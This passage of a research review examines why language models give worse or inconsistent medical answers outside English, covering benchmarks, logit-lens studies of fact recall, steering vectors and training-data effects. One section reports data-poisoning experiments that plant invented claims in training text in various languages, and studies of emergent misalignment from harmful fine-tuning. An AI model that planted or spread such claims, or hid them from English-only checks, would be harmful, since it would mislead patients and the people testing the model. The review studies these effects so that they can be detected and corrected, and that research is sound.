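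Across all tasks combined, the models did best in the high-resource group and worst in the low-resource group (Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali). One of the sharpest drops came when the researchers told models to admit uncertainty instead of guessing. The small model Phi-4-mini did so 91% of the time in the middle group (Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali) and 25% in the low-resource group.

On other measures, the group that contains English did not come out ahead:

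| Measure | Model | High-resource group | Middle group | Low-resource group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer about a drug too new for it to know | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.9% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| Resists prompts designed to draw out unsafe medical advice | Qwen3 32B | 53.7% | 55.4% | 61.4% |
| Reveals a patient's private details (lower is better) | Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% |
| Completes a sentence with a gender-neutral word | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.5% | 83.7% | 52.8% |

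The measures for new drugs, unsafe requests and private details all reward a model for holding back, so a model may score well because it understood less of a question and declined it or missed the private detail in it. None of the four measures assesses whether medical advice is right, so good scores on them don't offset the losses in accuracy.

### Hindi in Roman letters

Hindi books and newspapers use the Devanagari script, but people typing on a phone often write Hindi in Roman letters, with improvised spelling and some English words. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and carers sent to an Indian maternal health charity. Of the 860 Hindi messages in their sample, 702 were in Roman letters.

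Eight models sorted each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. For most models, scores in native scripts matched or slightly exceeded those in English. The leading models' scores, averaged over Hindi, four other Indian languages and Nepali, were 1 to 8 points lower in Roman letters than in native scripts.

One woman wrote "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", asking what she should and shouldn't do in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o classified the message as too vague, but it correctly classified a similar question in Marathi's own script as not an emergency.

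Different people wrote these messages about different problems, so they are not matched question pairs. To hold the medical content constant, the researchers took 453 health prompts, mostly in English, and had GPT-4o write each one in both native and Roman script. Models still scored 5.4 points lower on average in Roman script. The loss was about 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest proprietary model they tested. Converting the real Roman-script messages into native script before sorting raised GPT-4o's score from 75.9 to 80.1, which also suggests that spelling is the cause.

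The worst mistake in this task is to classify a real emergency as not urgent. On average, four of the strongest models did this for 16% of emergencies in English, 21% in native scripts and 15% in Roman letters. They judged 19% of Roman-script emergencies too vague, against 12% in native scripts. Roman spelling therefore mostly made the models less useful, while they dismissed emergencies most often in native scripts, where their overall scores looked as good as in English. The comparison with English is rough because the sample had only 321 English messages, and few of them can have been emergencies.

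Khullar and colleagues also examined why models failed on Roman script. They used GPT-5.1 to classify whether Qwen3 32B's written reasoning showed that it had understood each message it sorted wrongly. Among the real messages it sorted wrongly, GPT-5.1 classified 73% of those in Hindi as understood, but only 26% of those in Telugu. If these classifications are reliable, Qwen3 32B understood most of the Hindi messages it sorted wrongly but still drew the wrong conclusion.

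The paper estimates that the difference between scripts could cause nearly two million extra errors at this charity alone. This estimate is hypothetical and assumes that a model sorts a message from each of the 41 million people the charity has reached.

Sorting a message is also much easier than answering it. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses*, Bhanusree, Vissamsetty and colleagues (2026) had gynaecologists rate ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Perplexity's answers to pregnancy questions. They concluded that the model and the language of the question both matter. In March 2026 they still described language models' performance on maternal health in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Urdu as unstudied.

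*The Invisible Gap* (November 2026) tested how well GPT-5.5 and three other models write Hindi, Telugu and Kannada in Roman letters. All four models got their best automatic scores in Hindi. Three native speakers, one for each language, then scored 72 examples, and the paper concludes in its subtitle that generation "fails where automatic metrics succeed". Good automatic scores in Roman-script Hindi are therefore not evidence that a patient would get a clear answer, and similarity scores of this kind can't establish that medical advice is safe.

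### Has the gap closed at the frontier?

Frontier models have nearly closed the gap in Swahili. The five proprietary models in *HealMed* lost only 2 to 5 points in Swahili on the fixed-answer examples, about as much as the average model lost in German or Spanish. The newer models that have since replaced them may well do better.

In Zulu, the same five models lost between 6 and 13 points. Claude Opus 4.8 got 74 of 75 questions from one set of medical licensing examinations right in English and 59 right in Zulu. It therefore answered at least 15 questions correctly in English and wrongly in Zulu, which is more than a trivial gap. However, choosing a wrong letter in an examination is not the same as giving harmful advice. Answers to the open questions could have shown harm, but the only evidence on them in Zulu is the judge's unchecked scores.

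GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each refused at most 0.25% of the open questions in each of the nine languages, but refusal rates don't measure whether the answers were correct.

The evidence does not establish the claim for Hindi. Strong models sort Hindi messages in Devanagari about as well as English ones by overall score, but most people who wrote to the Indian charity used Roman letters. In a convincing test, current models would answer the same health questions in English, Devanagari Hindi and Roman-script Hindi, and doctors who read Hindi would grade the written answers for harm.

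## How a model recalls a fact when asked in another language

When Claude Opus 4.8 answers an exam question correctly in English but wrongly in Zulu, the model probably contains the fact it needs. To find out why it doesn't recall that fact in Zulu, researchers have to read and change the model's internal numbers, which the developers of frontier models keep private. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small open models and simple facts, such as the capital of Canada.

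In the most common account, the model reads the question in the user's language, retrieves the fact in a form close to English, and converts the answer into the user's language just before producing it. The model can then give a wrong answer because it fails to retrieve the fact, or because it retrieves the fact but fails to convert it.

### Reading a model layer by layer

A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers, and each layer updates that list. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token by an output matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities:

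probability of a token = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, performs this last step early. It multiplies the hidden state from a middle layer by the same output matrix, which shows the word the model would rank highest if it stopped there. Repeating this at every layer shows where a word such as "Ottawa" reaches the top and where another word replaces it.

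In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) used the lens to follow one Chinese question, "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:", through LLaMA2, a model with seven billion parameters and 32 layers. They averaged over many questions to find roughly where each stage falls. Around layer 9, the hidden state reflects the kind of fact the question asks for, in this case a capital. From about layer 12, the answer rises in the ranking, and for this question the top-ranked word in the middle layers is the English "Ottawa". At about layer 28, the model starts to switch to Chinese, but its final answer is the Chinese word for Toronto.

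The wrong answer, Toronto, is plausible and written in correct Chinese. A similar error in a medical answer could change the name of a drug or the number of months.

### How often the model finds the answer and loses it

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the two kinds of failure in Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion parameters and 28 layers. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The main religion in Thailand is" and checked the next word. They tested 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, for a total of 2,862 items. The facts cover ten subjects, including currencies, religions and the instruments that musicians play.

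Outside English, the model completed 21.3% of the sentences correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer was the top word at layer 21, but the model went on to produce something else. For 1,000 questions in the five other languages, that works out as follows:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 213 |
| Wrong answer, although the correct English word led at layer 21 | 171 |
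| Wrong answer, and the correct English word did not lead at layer 21 | 616 |

The 616 questions include facts that the model lacks in every language. On Lu and colleagues' test set, which was half of the data, the model completed only 61% of the English sentences correctly. At that rate, it would miss about 390 of the 1,000 questions even in English. If all 390 were among the 616, the model would still have failed to retrieve about 230 answers that it can give in English. By this measure, failed retrieval is at least as common as failed conversion.

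However, the measure depends heavily on the layer. The correct English word led in 12% of the errors at layer 20 and in 51% at layer 26. The layer 26 figure is hard to interpret because the researchers accepted any token that formed part of the English answer, and such a fragment may also belong to the French or Spanish word. Between layers 22 and 25 the share stayed close to a quarter, so "about a fifth" is a fair but imprecise summary.

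Not every correct answer visibly passes through English. In about a quarter of the correct answers, the English word did not lead at layer 21. The model may have reached these answers another way, or the lens may have missed the English stage.

The average also combines languages with very different results. The model answered 46% of the test questions correctly in French and 2% in Chinese. For 18% of the Chinese questions, the correct English word ranked first at layer 21, but the model never converted it into Chinese.

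An inability to translate does not fully explain the conversion failures. When Lu and colleagues told the model to translate the same answer words, it succeeded 56.1% of the time. Converting a recalled fact and translating a word on request both relied on layers 22 to 27, but they activated the units in those layers in different patterns. The average cosine similarity between the patterns was only 0.5, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The model seems to use only part of its explicit translation mechanism to convert a recalled fact.

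Retrieval errors arise earlier, in the middle layers. For the sentence about Thailand, "religion" should lead in these layers before "Buddhism" replaces it. At layer 16, a word of this kind led in 43.3% of the English sentences and 32.7% of those in other languages. For each kind of fact, Lu and colleagues also switched off the five attention heads (components that move information between words) that mattered most in English. This made the model much worse on questions it had answered correctly in other languages, but had little effect on those it had answered wrongly. The experiment is stronger evidence than the lens alone because it shows that correct answers in other languages depend on the same components as correct answers in English.

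### Two vectors that recover some of the answers

If the model has the facts but fails to use the right mechanism to recall them, changing its hidden state might help. Lu and colleagues tried this by adding two vectors (lists of numbers) to the hidden state of the final token.

The translation vector aims to improve conversion. At a given layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all their translation prompts and subtracted the average over their fact-recall prompts:

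Δ = mean hidden state for translation − mean hidden state for recall

new hidden state = old hidden state + Δ

Adding this vector at layer 21 made the model turn a correct English word into a correct final answer 67.7% of the time, up from 39.6%, averaged over the five languages.

The recall vector aims to improve retrieval. The researchers put five worked examples before each training question and averaged the resulting hidden states at layer 3. They then added this average, at double strength, to the same layer while the model answered questions without examples:

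r = mean hidden state for recall with five examples

new hidden state = old hidden state + 2r

When they combined the vectors, they moved the translation vector to layer 25 and doubled its strength too. The percentage of correct answers on the test questions changed as follows:

| Language | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
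| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| All five | 20.1 | 31.5 | 39.4 | 41.2 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

The paper's headline gains are slightly lower, at 37.6 points for the weakest language and 19 points on average. Either way, accuracy outside English roughly doubled without any further training. The vectors are averages over many facts and languages, so they can hardly supply the answer to a particular question. They also helped with kinds of fact the researchers had not used to make them. Many of the extra correct answers must therefore have come from knowledge already in the model. Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion when English names in the prompt had a similar effect.

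But the recall vector also raised the English score by 11 points, so some of its benefit must come from making the task clearer in any language, for example by signalling that a short factual answer should follow. Including five worked examples in the prompt helped even more. Even with both vectors, the model remained more than 20 points less accurate in other languages than in English.

### A second line of evidence

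Wang and colleagues reached a similar explanation using different models and questions. They assembled 2,619 facts in 17 languages and tested LLaMA2 in 12 of them and BLOOM, a much smaller model, in seven. They checked whole answers instead of only the first token, which can be the same for right and wrong answers. The Chinese names for South America and Antarctica, for instance, begin with the same token.

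They also compared hidden states directly, without the lens. For the same fact in English and another language, cosine similarity rose to about 0.8 in the middle layers and fell again near the end. To see what the languages had in common, they compared "the capital of Canada" in one language with "the capital of Spain" and "the official language of Spain" in another. Similarity fell first for pairs about different kinds of fact, and later for pairs about the same kind of fact for different countries. The model therefore seems to identify the kind of fact requested and then find the answer, in a form that different languages largely share.

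That shared form is closer to English in some models than in others. English made up 89.7% of LLaMA2's training text, and the lens showed mostly English words in its middle and upper layers. BLOOM's training text was 31.3% English, and the lens showed a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages written in the Latin alphabet in its layers.

Wang and colleagues identify conversion as the main point of failure, whereas most errors in *Paths Not Taken* occurred before it. The findings differ partly because Wang and colleagues set out to study errors on facts that a model gets right in English, which excludes facts it never learned.

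Their own repair suggests that conversion is only part of the problem. They replaced the last layers with a linear function, f(h) = Wh + b, that estimates the final hidden state from h, the hidden state at a late layer. For each language, they fitted W and b to questions the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, which removes about one error in six in each model. A better replacement might remove more, especially in LLaMA2, where the replacement started at layer 30, after the switch of language had begun.

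### Facts that English misses

Models can sometimes recall a fact in another language but not in English. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) found that several models correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili. If models retrieved everything through English, a question in English should always work at least as well as the same question in another language.

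The researchers asked 14 open models about 800 questions in each of 13 languages. Each question asked which country a person, city, landmark or festival belonged to. They compared questions in the language of the country concerned, such as Arabic for Saudi Arabia, with questions about the same countries in other languages:

| Model | Errors in the country's own language | Errors in other languages |
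|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.6% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.7% | 66.0% |

All 14 models did better in the country's own language. However, a model that knew nothing about Al Shashai could correctly guess "Saudi Arabia" simply because the question was in Arabic. The study does not separate such guesses from knowledge, so the table probably exaggerates how much the models know only in the local language. Most models also made relatively few errors in English overall.

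*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem by using multiple-choice questions, largely from local examinations, in 91 languages. On questions about a particular region, all four commercial models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did better in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Eighteen of the 20 open models did better in English, by up to 11 points. Larger open models were more accurate in general, but there was no reliable evidence that they had a smaller gap between English and other languages.

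GPT-5.5 made the English translations, and people did not check all of them, so some of the commercial models' lower scores in English may come from bad translations. Questions unrelated to any region, such as physics questions, give a rough estimate of this effect. GPT-5.5 scored 2.7 points higher in the original language than in English on these questions, and 9.1 points higher on questions about knowledge found mainly in local sources. Local terms are the hardest to translate, so this comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from better recall in the original language. It is still large enough to make it unlikely that the strongest models store facts only in English.

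A model can also fail before it retrieves a fact, by misreading the question. When Aggarwal and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B in English where Dijon is, it correctly answered France. When they asked in Hindi, it misread the city's name as "De Janeiro" and answered Brazil. Better retrieval or conversion would not have prevented this error.

Stronger models also have trouble with names. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) took questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language and asked models those questions in other languages. Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70% of the lost accuracy when names were spelled as in the original article. This matters for medicine, where a question may depend on the name of a drug or a local remedy, such as *agbo* in the Hausa study.

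### Is the middle stage really English?

Two studies from late 2026 revise the account. One changes hidden states to test the order of the stages, and the other disputes what the logit lens measures.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested three models with four to nine billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions that a model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Working one layer at a time, they copied the final token's hidden state from the correct run into the incorrect run. In Gemma 3 4B, copying at layer 16 left accuracy at 22%, while copying at layer 17 raised it to 71%. Copying a hidden state from a different question left accuracy near 25%, which is chance for four options. The state from layer 17 onward must therefore carry information about the particular answer.

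In translation tasks, by contrast, a hidden state from any successful translation into English could switch the output to English at layer 16, regardless of the sentence's content. The tendency towards English thus appears one layer before the content does. The model settles on another language, such as Norwegian rather than Swedish, much later, at around layer 24 of 34. The other two models showed the same order, though in Llama 3.1 8B the first two steps overlapped more. A model therefore seems to shift towards English before the content appears, rather than finding a fact and then putting it into English. The experiment supports this sequence of stages but does not test memory for facts, because the passage in a reading-comprehension test supplies the answer.

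Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, question whether the middle stage is as English as the logit lens suggests. They compared the logit lens with two other methods on the same hidden states. The first, the tuned lens, applies a learned correction for the difference between a middle layer and the last one before reading out words. The second ignores words and measures which language's typical hidden states the current one most resembles. The logit lens gave the most weight to English, while the other two methods favoured the languages in the task. The differences were smaller in models with more multilingual training.

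None of the three can be treated as the true answer, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. The tuned lens's correction may itself pull the result towards the language of the final output. But the disagreement affects how to read the counts in *Paths Not Taken*. Some of the 616 answers that seemed never to appear may have been present in a form that the ordinary lens cannot turn into an English word.

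The experiments that change hidden states are less exposed to this objection because they measure the model's final answers. Other methods also support the existence of shared middle layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found shared representations in those layers, and found that models remain better in English even after training on equal amounts of text in each language. The safest version of the account is that languages share much of the machinery for recall, and that models can often use it most easily in English.

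### Scattered answers in frontier models

Piratla and colleagues offer a different explanation of the gap, based on five larger models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1. They could not inspect the commercial models' hidden states, so they asked each question ten times and compared the answers. If a language barrier prevents a model from recalling a fact, its answers in the other language should converge on something unrelated to the correct answer. They should instead scatter around the correct answer if the model can recall the fact but is unsure of it.

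Models' answers mostly scattered when a question was asked in another language. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably said in Hindi that Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, was founded in 1992, which is correct. Its answers in other languages varied widely, but their average was close to 1992. The researchers estimate that about 90% of the Wikipedia questions fit this pattern, as did about 95% of those on a multiple-choice test that mixed languages within each question. When a model was very consistent in the original language, the gap between languages nearly disappeared.

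The estimate for the Wikipedia questions is less reliable than it looks. It averages the answers from eleven languages before comparing them with the original, so a consistent error in one language could disappear. The researchers report the same trend for different combinations of higher- and lower-resource languages, but caution that it may not hold for languages that are rare in the training data.

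Scatter is compatible with the three stages, because weak retrieval could leave several answers with similar probabilities, and the model would then choose among them almost at random. However, the facts it misses are not random. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) predicted whether a model would miss a fact in another language from how the model represents that fact in English. The predictions beat chance in nine of ten languages for both Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 14B.

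Because of scatter, a patient who asks the same Hausa question about stopping tuberculosis treatment could get the right answer one day and the wrong one the next. A test with one answer per question cannot detect this. Making the model choose its most probable token every time, as Oladimeji and colleagues did, does not help either. With that setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash always dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986, whereas its answers at the normal setting averaged 1991.7.

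### From single facts to medical advice

The account of recall has helped researchers design remedies. One is the consistency training in *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026), which rewards a model for answering correctly in every language. It is much less certain whether the account explains harmful medical advice.

One difficulty is that advice about tuberculosis takes several sentences, whereas "Buddhism" is a single word that the logit lens can track at one position in the text. To give the advice, the model has to recall the six-month rule, apply it to a patient who feels well after two months, and state the conclusion clearly. The experiments on capitals and religions also include nothing like a patient's mistaken belief, so they cannot explain why a model would agree with one.

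Another limitation is that Lu and colleagues used only five languages, all with plenty of digital text. The stages may be less distinct in lower-resource languages. When Qian and Scherrer asked Gemma to translate into Kashmiri, which it did very badly, the signals for language and content no longer appeared at separate layers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that hidden states moved towards an English-centred path most clearly in higher-resource languages and when the model was right. The path may therefore be weakest in languages such as Hausa or Zulu, where the harm is most likely. Llama 3.1's tendency to answer Hausa questions in Swahili could be a failure of the late step that selects the language, but nobody has traced it through the layers.

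The little direct evidence on medical facts suggests that models lack the knowledge rather than fail to retrieve it. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), physicians examined answers from small models in English, Italian and Spanish and concluded that limited medical knowledge was the main obstacle. However, they judged the written answers, which don't show whether a model lacks a fact or fails to retrieve it. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) notes that earlier research on medical models left this question open.

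## What training supplies in each language

If a model gives the six-month tuberculosis rule correctly in English but gets it wrong in Hausa, something in its training produced the difference. The training data may contain too little Hausa text about tuberculosis, or some of that text may be false. Or developers may have tuned the model's medical answers only in English, which did not improve its answers in Hausa. Some researchers have changed a model's training and observed the result, which can establish a cause. Others have compared existing models or languages, which differ in many ways, so their results are only correlations.

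### Too little text in the language

*Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found significant inconsistencies between models' health answers in different languages. Much the same group then looked for an explanation in Wikipedia, which many developers use as training text. *Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A* (Schlicht, Sayin and colleagues, 2025) compared 502 articles on popular health topics, such as vaccination and diabetes, in five languages. Software split each article into single facts and searched for the same facts in the other language's version.

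| Wikipedia edition | Paragraphs | Facts | English facts also found in this edition | This edition's facts also found in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26,752 | 205,468 | – | – |
| German | 18,284 | 118,268 | 23% | 98% |
| Italian | 14,846 | 96,342 | 27% | 54% |
| Turkish | 8,554 | 47,711 | 34% | 92% |
| Chinese | 728 | 6,155 | 7% | 59% |

English clearly has the most text, but the percentages are rough. When native speakers checked 50 facts per language, the matching software scored 0.84 out of 1 for Turkish but only 0.64 for Italian, where random guessing scored 0.54. The Chinese total averages about one and a half paragraphs per article, so low that the software may have missed some text.

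The researchers then generated 2,901 health questions from these facts and asked them of three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Aya Expanse 32B and Qwen3-Next 80B). An automatic score measured how well each answer agreed with the matching passage in English and in the other language. For questions in German, Italian, Turkish and Chinese, all three models' answers agreed more with the English passage, by 0.4 to 6.6 points out of 100.

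Part of this preference for English may come from the scoring. When several English passages matched a question, the researchers kept only the highest score, which gave English more chances at a high score. They also had to translate the non-English passages into English before scoring them, and translation errors could have lowered those scores.

The answers changed a lot when the researchers supplied a passage from the other language's Wikipedia. Llama's agreement with the Turkish passages rose from 17 to 79, and its agreement with the English ones rose from 22 to 59. However, the researchers asked the questions in English, translated the passages into English first, and scored the answers against the same kind of text they had supplied. The result therefore shows that models follow text in a prompt, but it is little evidence of what they learned in training. When the researchers instead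 supplied medical research papers about the relevant country, the answers agreed most with English Wikipedia.

The study can't show that a shortage of text causes wrong answers, because every question came from a fact that appears in both languages. Article length was only weakly correlated with answer quality. The correlation was below 0.2 in German, Italian and Turkish, and in Chinese the correlation with factual agreement reached about 0.3. Schlicht and colleagues caution that they measured agreement with Wikipedia, not clinical correctness.

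Arabic test scores give some support to the idea that more text helps. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* compares many models on four Arabic tests of medicine and biology. Six Arabic or multilingual models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged between 40% and 45%, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 37%. The paper emphasises that these models did worse than larger general-purpose ones, but size could explain the gap. The comparison with Llama, at similar size, is fairer, although the models also differ in design and tuning.

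*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* directly tested the effect of the language mixture by training otherwise similar models on different mixtures, and found that the mixture shaped the models' internal representations. The models remained better in English even with equal amounts of text in each language, so a shortage of text in other languages cannot fully explain the gap.

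### False text in the language

False text is easier to study because researchers can plant it. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, took 100 news stories and inserted an invented claim into each. One story described an exhibition of AI art at a New York museum, and the false version added that some of the works contained subliminal messages.

They then trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B, each on 10,000 true articles in English and 2,000 false ones. The false articles were in a different language for each copy: English, German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian. A tenth copy received only the true articles. The researchers then asked each copy 100 questions about the invented claims in all nine languages, and GPT-4 checked the answers for those claims.

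The copy trained without the false articles almost never produced their claims, so the articles must have caused the claims in the other copies. The claims appeared in at least 60 of 100 answers when the question was in the language of the false articles. They also appeared when the question was in another language, often in more than 40 of 100 answers if the article and question languages were both higher-resource.

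If a false claim about tuberculosis spreads from German training text to the model's English answers, the model is wrong in both languages, and an English test can detect the error. For a model to be right in English and wrong in another language, the false claim has to stay mostly in the language where the model learned it.

This happened with the copy trained on false Hausa articles, which produced the claims in 82 answers to Hausa questions but in no more than 11 answers in any other language. (Elsewhere the paper reports a minimum of 20 for English questions, whatever the language of the false articles, which contradicts the maximum of 11.) False text in a lower-resource language could produce errors that an English test would rarely reveal. But an answer without the planted claim may still be wrong, and the experiment did not check whether the English answers were correct.

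The true articles were only in English, so they also provide evidence about what happens when a language lacks training text on a topic. When Lu and Koehn asked about the articles in other languages, the answers consistently scored above 7 out of 10 for accuracy and detail in higher-resource languages, but typically only above 4 in lower-resource ones. Information from the English text reached other languages unevenly. However, some of the lower scores may reflect poor writing or misunderstood questions, and the researchers did not train a copy of the model on true Hausa articles for comparison.

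### Removing a falsehood only in English

A shared error can also turn into an error in one language if developers correct it only in English. Lu and Koehn tested this with unlearning, which is further training to make a model forget something. They adjusted each model to minimise:

average loss on true articles − average loss on false articles

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Minimising the loss on the true articles minus the loss on the false ones keeps the model good at predicting the true articles while making it worse at predicting the false ones.

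When the false articles had been in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers across all languages. The results were less uniform when the false articles had been in another language:

| Language used for unlearning | Questions in English | Questions in the false articles' language | Other higher-resource languages | Other lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% fewer false answers | 55% fewer | 63% fewer | Smaller reductions, some increases |
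| The false articles' language | 11% more | 97% fewer | Little change | 84% fewer |
| Half English, half the false articles' language | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed |

Suppose a falsehood from German text appears in 40 of 100 English answers and 70 of 100 German ones. At the rates in the first row, unlearning in English would leave it in about 4 English answers and 32 German ones. A developer who tested only in English would conclude that the model had almost stopped repeating the falsehood.

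Unlearning in 20 languages did not help when they included neither English nor the language of the false articles. False answers increased afterward by 30% in English and 117% in lower-resource languages.

Some of the reductions may also reflect general damage to the model. In a repeat of the procedure, unlearning only in the language of the false articles cut accuracy on mathematics and science questions from 92% to 67% in English and from 30% to 7% in Hausa. Unlearning in a mixture of English and that language left both scores unchanged.

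This is strong evidence of causation, but the conditions were artificial. Each false claim appeared in 20 articles, and the false articles made up a sixth of the total. The experiment does not show how much false medical text real training data contains, or how often developers remove errors only in English.

### How far English tuning reaches

Deliberately harmful tuning can also show whether training in English affects other languages. Tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports this effect from tuning on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong ones.

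The 2026 paper *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* applied harmful tuning in English to Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters. It then tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The models misbehaved in all eight languages, but to different degrees. The misbehaviour also seemed to involve a shared direction, a similar pattern of change in the models' hidden states. The effects were strongest in the languages whose internal representations overlapped most with this direction.

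The tuning caused the misbehaviour, but the link between misbehaviour and overlap is a correlation across eight languages. The harmful training was in English, so the experiment produced nearly the reverse of the failure in this report's tuberculosis example. The result suggests that helpful tuning in English might also carry over only partly to Hausa or Hindi, but the researchers did not test that.

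*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* provides more direct evidence about protective tuning. It found that harmful prompts in a lower-resource language had similar internal representations whether they were translated literally or adapted to the local culture. Both kinds of prompt were only weakly connected to the patterns that models use to recognise harm in English. The paper describes this evidence as correlational, and the prompts were dangerous requests, so the findings don't show why a model would answer an innocent medical question wrongly.

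### Medical tuning in English

Oladimeji and colleagues suggest that medical tuning did not help in Hausa because tuning in English may even have narrowed the models' command of other languages. They call this a hypothesis because they could not examine the tuning data. Their comparison can't test it either, since the medical models also differed from the others in size and origin.

A better comparison is between a medical model and the general-purpose model it came from. *HealMed* includes two such pairs. MedGemma did better than Gemma 3 in English but worse in Zulu, while HuatuoGPT-o1 did better than Qwen2.5 in both languages, by a larger margin in Zulu. Only the first pair fits the idea that medical tuning improves performance in English but worsens it in other languages.

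The gain in Zulu may come mostly from HuatuoGPT-o1 following the instructions better, rather than from medical knowledge. Qwen2.5 got only 9% of one set of Zulu questions right, which is worse than guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

Medical tuning barely changed average scores in Arabic. On the four Arabic tests in *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap*, MedGemma 27B averaged 54.6% and Gemma 3 27B, which lacks the medical tuning, averaged 54.2%. If the English gain in *HealMed* is typical, the tuning widened the gap between English and Arabic without lowering the Arabic scores.

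Comparing two versions of a model gives better evidence of cause than comparing unrelated models, but developers may have changed several things between versions. To isolate the effect of training language, researchers would have to tune one copy of a model on medical examples in English and another on the same examples in English and Hausa, then test both in Hausa.

### Where Arabic answers go wrong

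The main experiment in *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* examines how Mistral Small 3.2 can answer a medical question correctly in English and wrongly in Arabic. Mistral Small 3.2 is a general-purpose model with 24 billion parameters and 40 layers, so this gap can occur without specialised medical tuning in English.

The model answered 57.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly in English and 50.8% in Arabic. Of the questions it got right in English, it got 29.6% wrong in Arabic. That is about 171 of every 1,000 questions in the set, while about 101 of every 1,000 were right only in Arabic. Because mismatches occurred in both directions, a correct answer only in English doesn't necessarily show knowledge that the model cannot use in Arabic. The model may have guessed some answers, and machine translation of the questions from Arabic into English could have introduced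 errors.

The researchers used the tuned lens to track the correct answer's probability through the model's layers. On questions the model got right only in English, the correct answer gained probability during the Arabic run, reached the English level around the middle of the model, and then lost probability before the output. When the model was wrong in both languages, the correct answer never gained much probability. This suggests that the model often had the relevant medical knowledge in Arabic but did not use it. This evidence is more direct than the physicians' judgement of written answers, which pointed to missing knowledge.

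Next, the researchers copied hidden states from the English run into the Arabic run, one layer at a time. Copying had almost no effect before layer 24, but at that layer it closed more than 80% of the gap between the languages. The largest effect was 171% of the gap, so the altered Arabic run did better than the English one on their measure. This shows that the hidden states affect the answer, but not that the Arabic run already contained the right one, because the copied state may have brought it over from English.

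To find where the two runs separate, the researchers compared the probabilities that each layer would give to the next word. The difference rose sharply at layer 34. They then tuned different groups of layers on about 18,000 Arabic exam questions, while also training the model to match its own English predictions at layer 34. They scored the results on exam questions and on short written answers:

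| Layers tuned | Arabic exam questions correct | Short written Arabic answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 30.1% |
| 1–24 | 60.7% | 29.0% |
| 1–34 | 62.1% | 29.7% |
| 24–40 | 53.5% | 38.1% |
| 34–40 | 47.3% | 26.5% |
| All 40 | 61.9% | 25.5% |

Among questions the model answered correctly in English, tuning layers 1 to 34 reduced the share it failed in Arabic from 29.6% to 19.0%. Tuning all 40 layers reduced it to 20.2%, so restricting the tuning made little difference on these questions. Training only the last few layers lowered the score, which supports the view that the problem begins in earlier layers.

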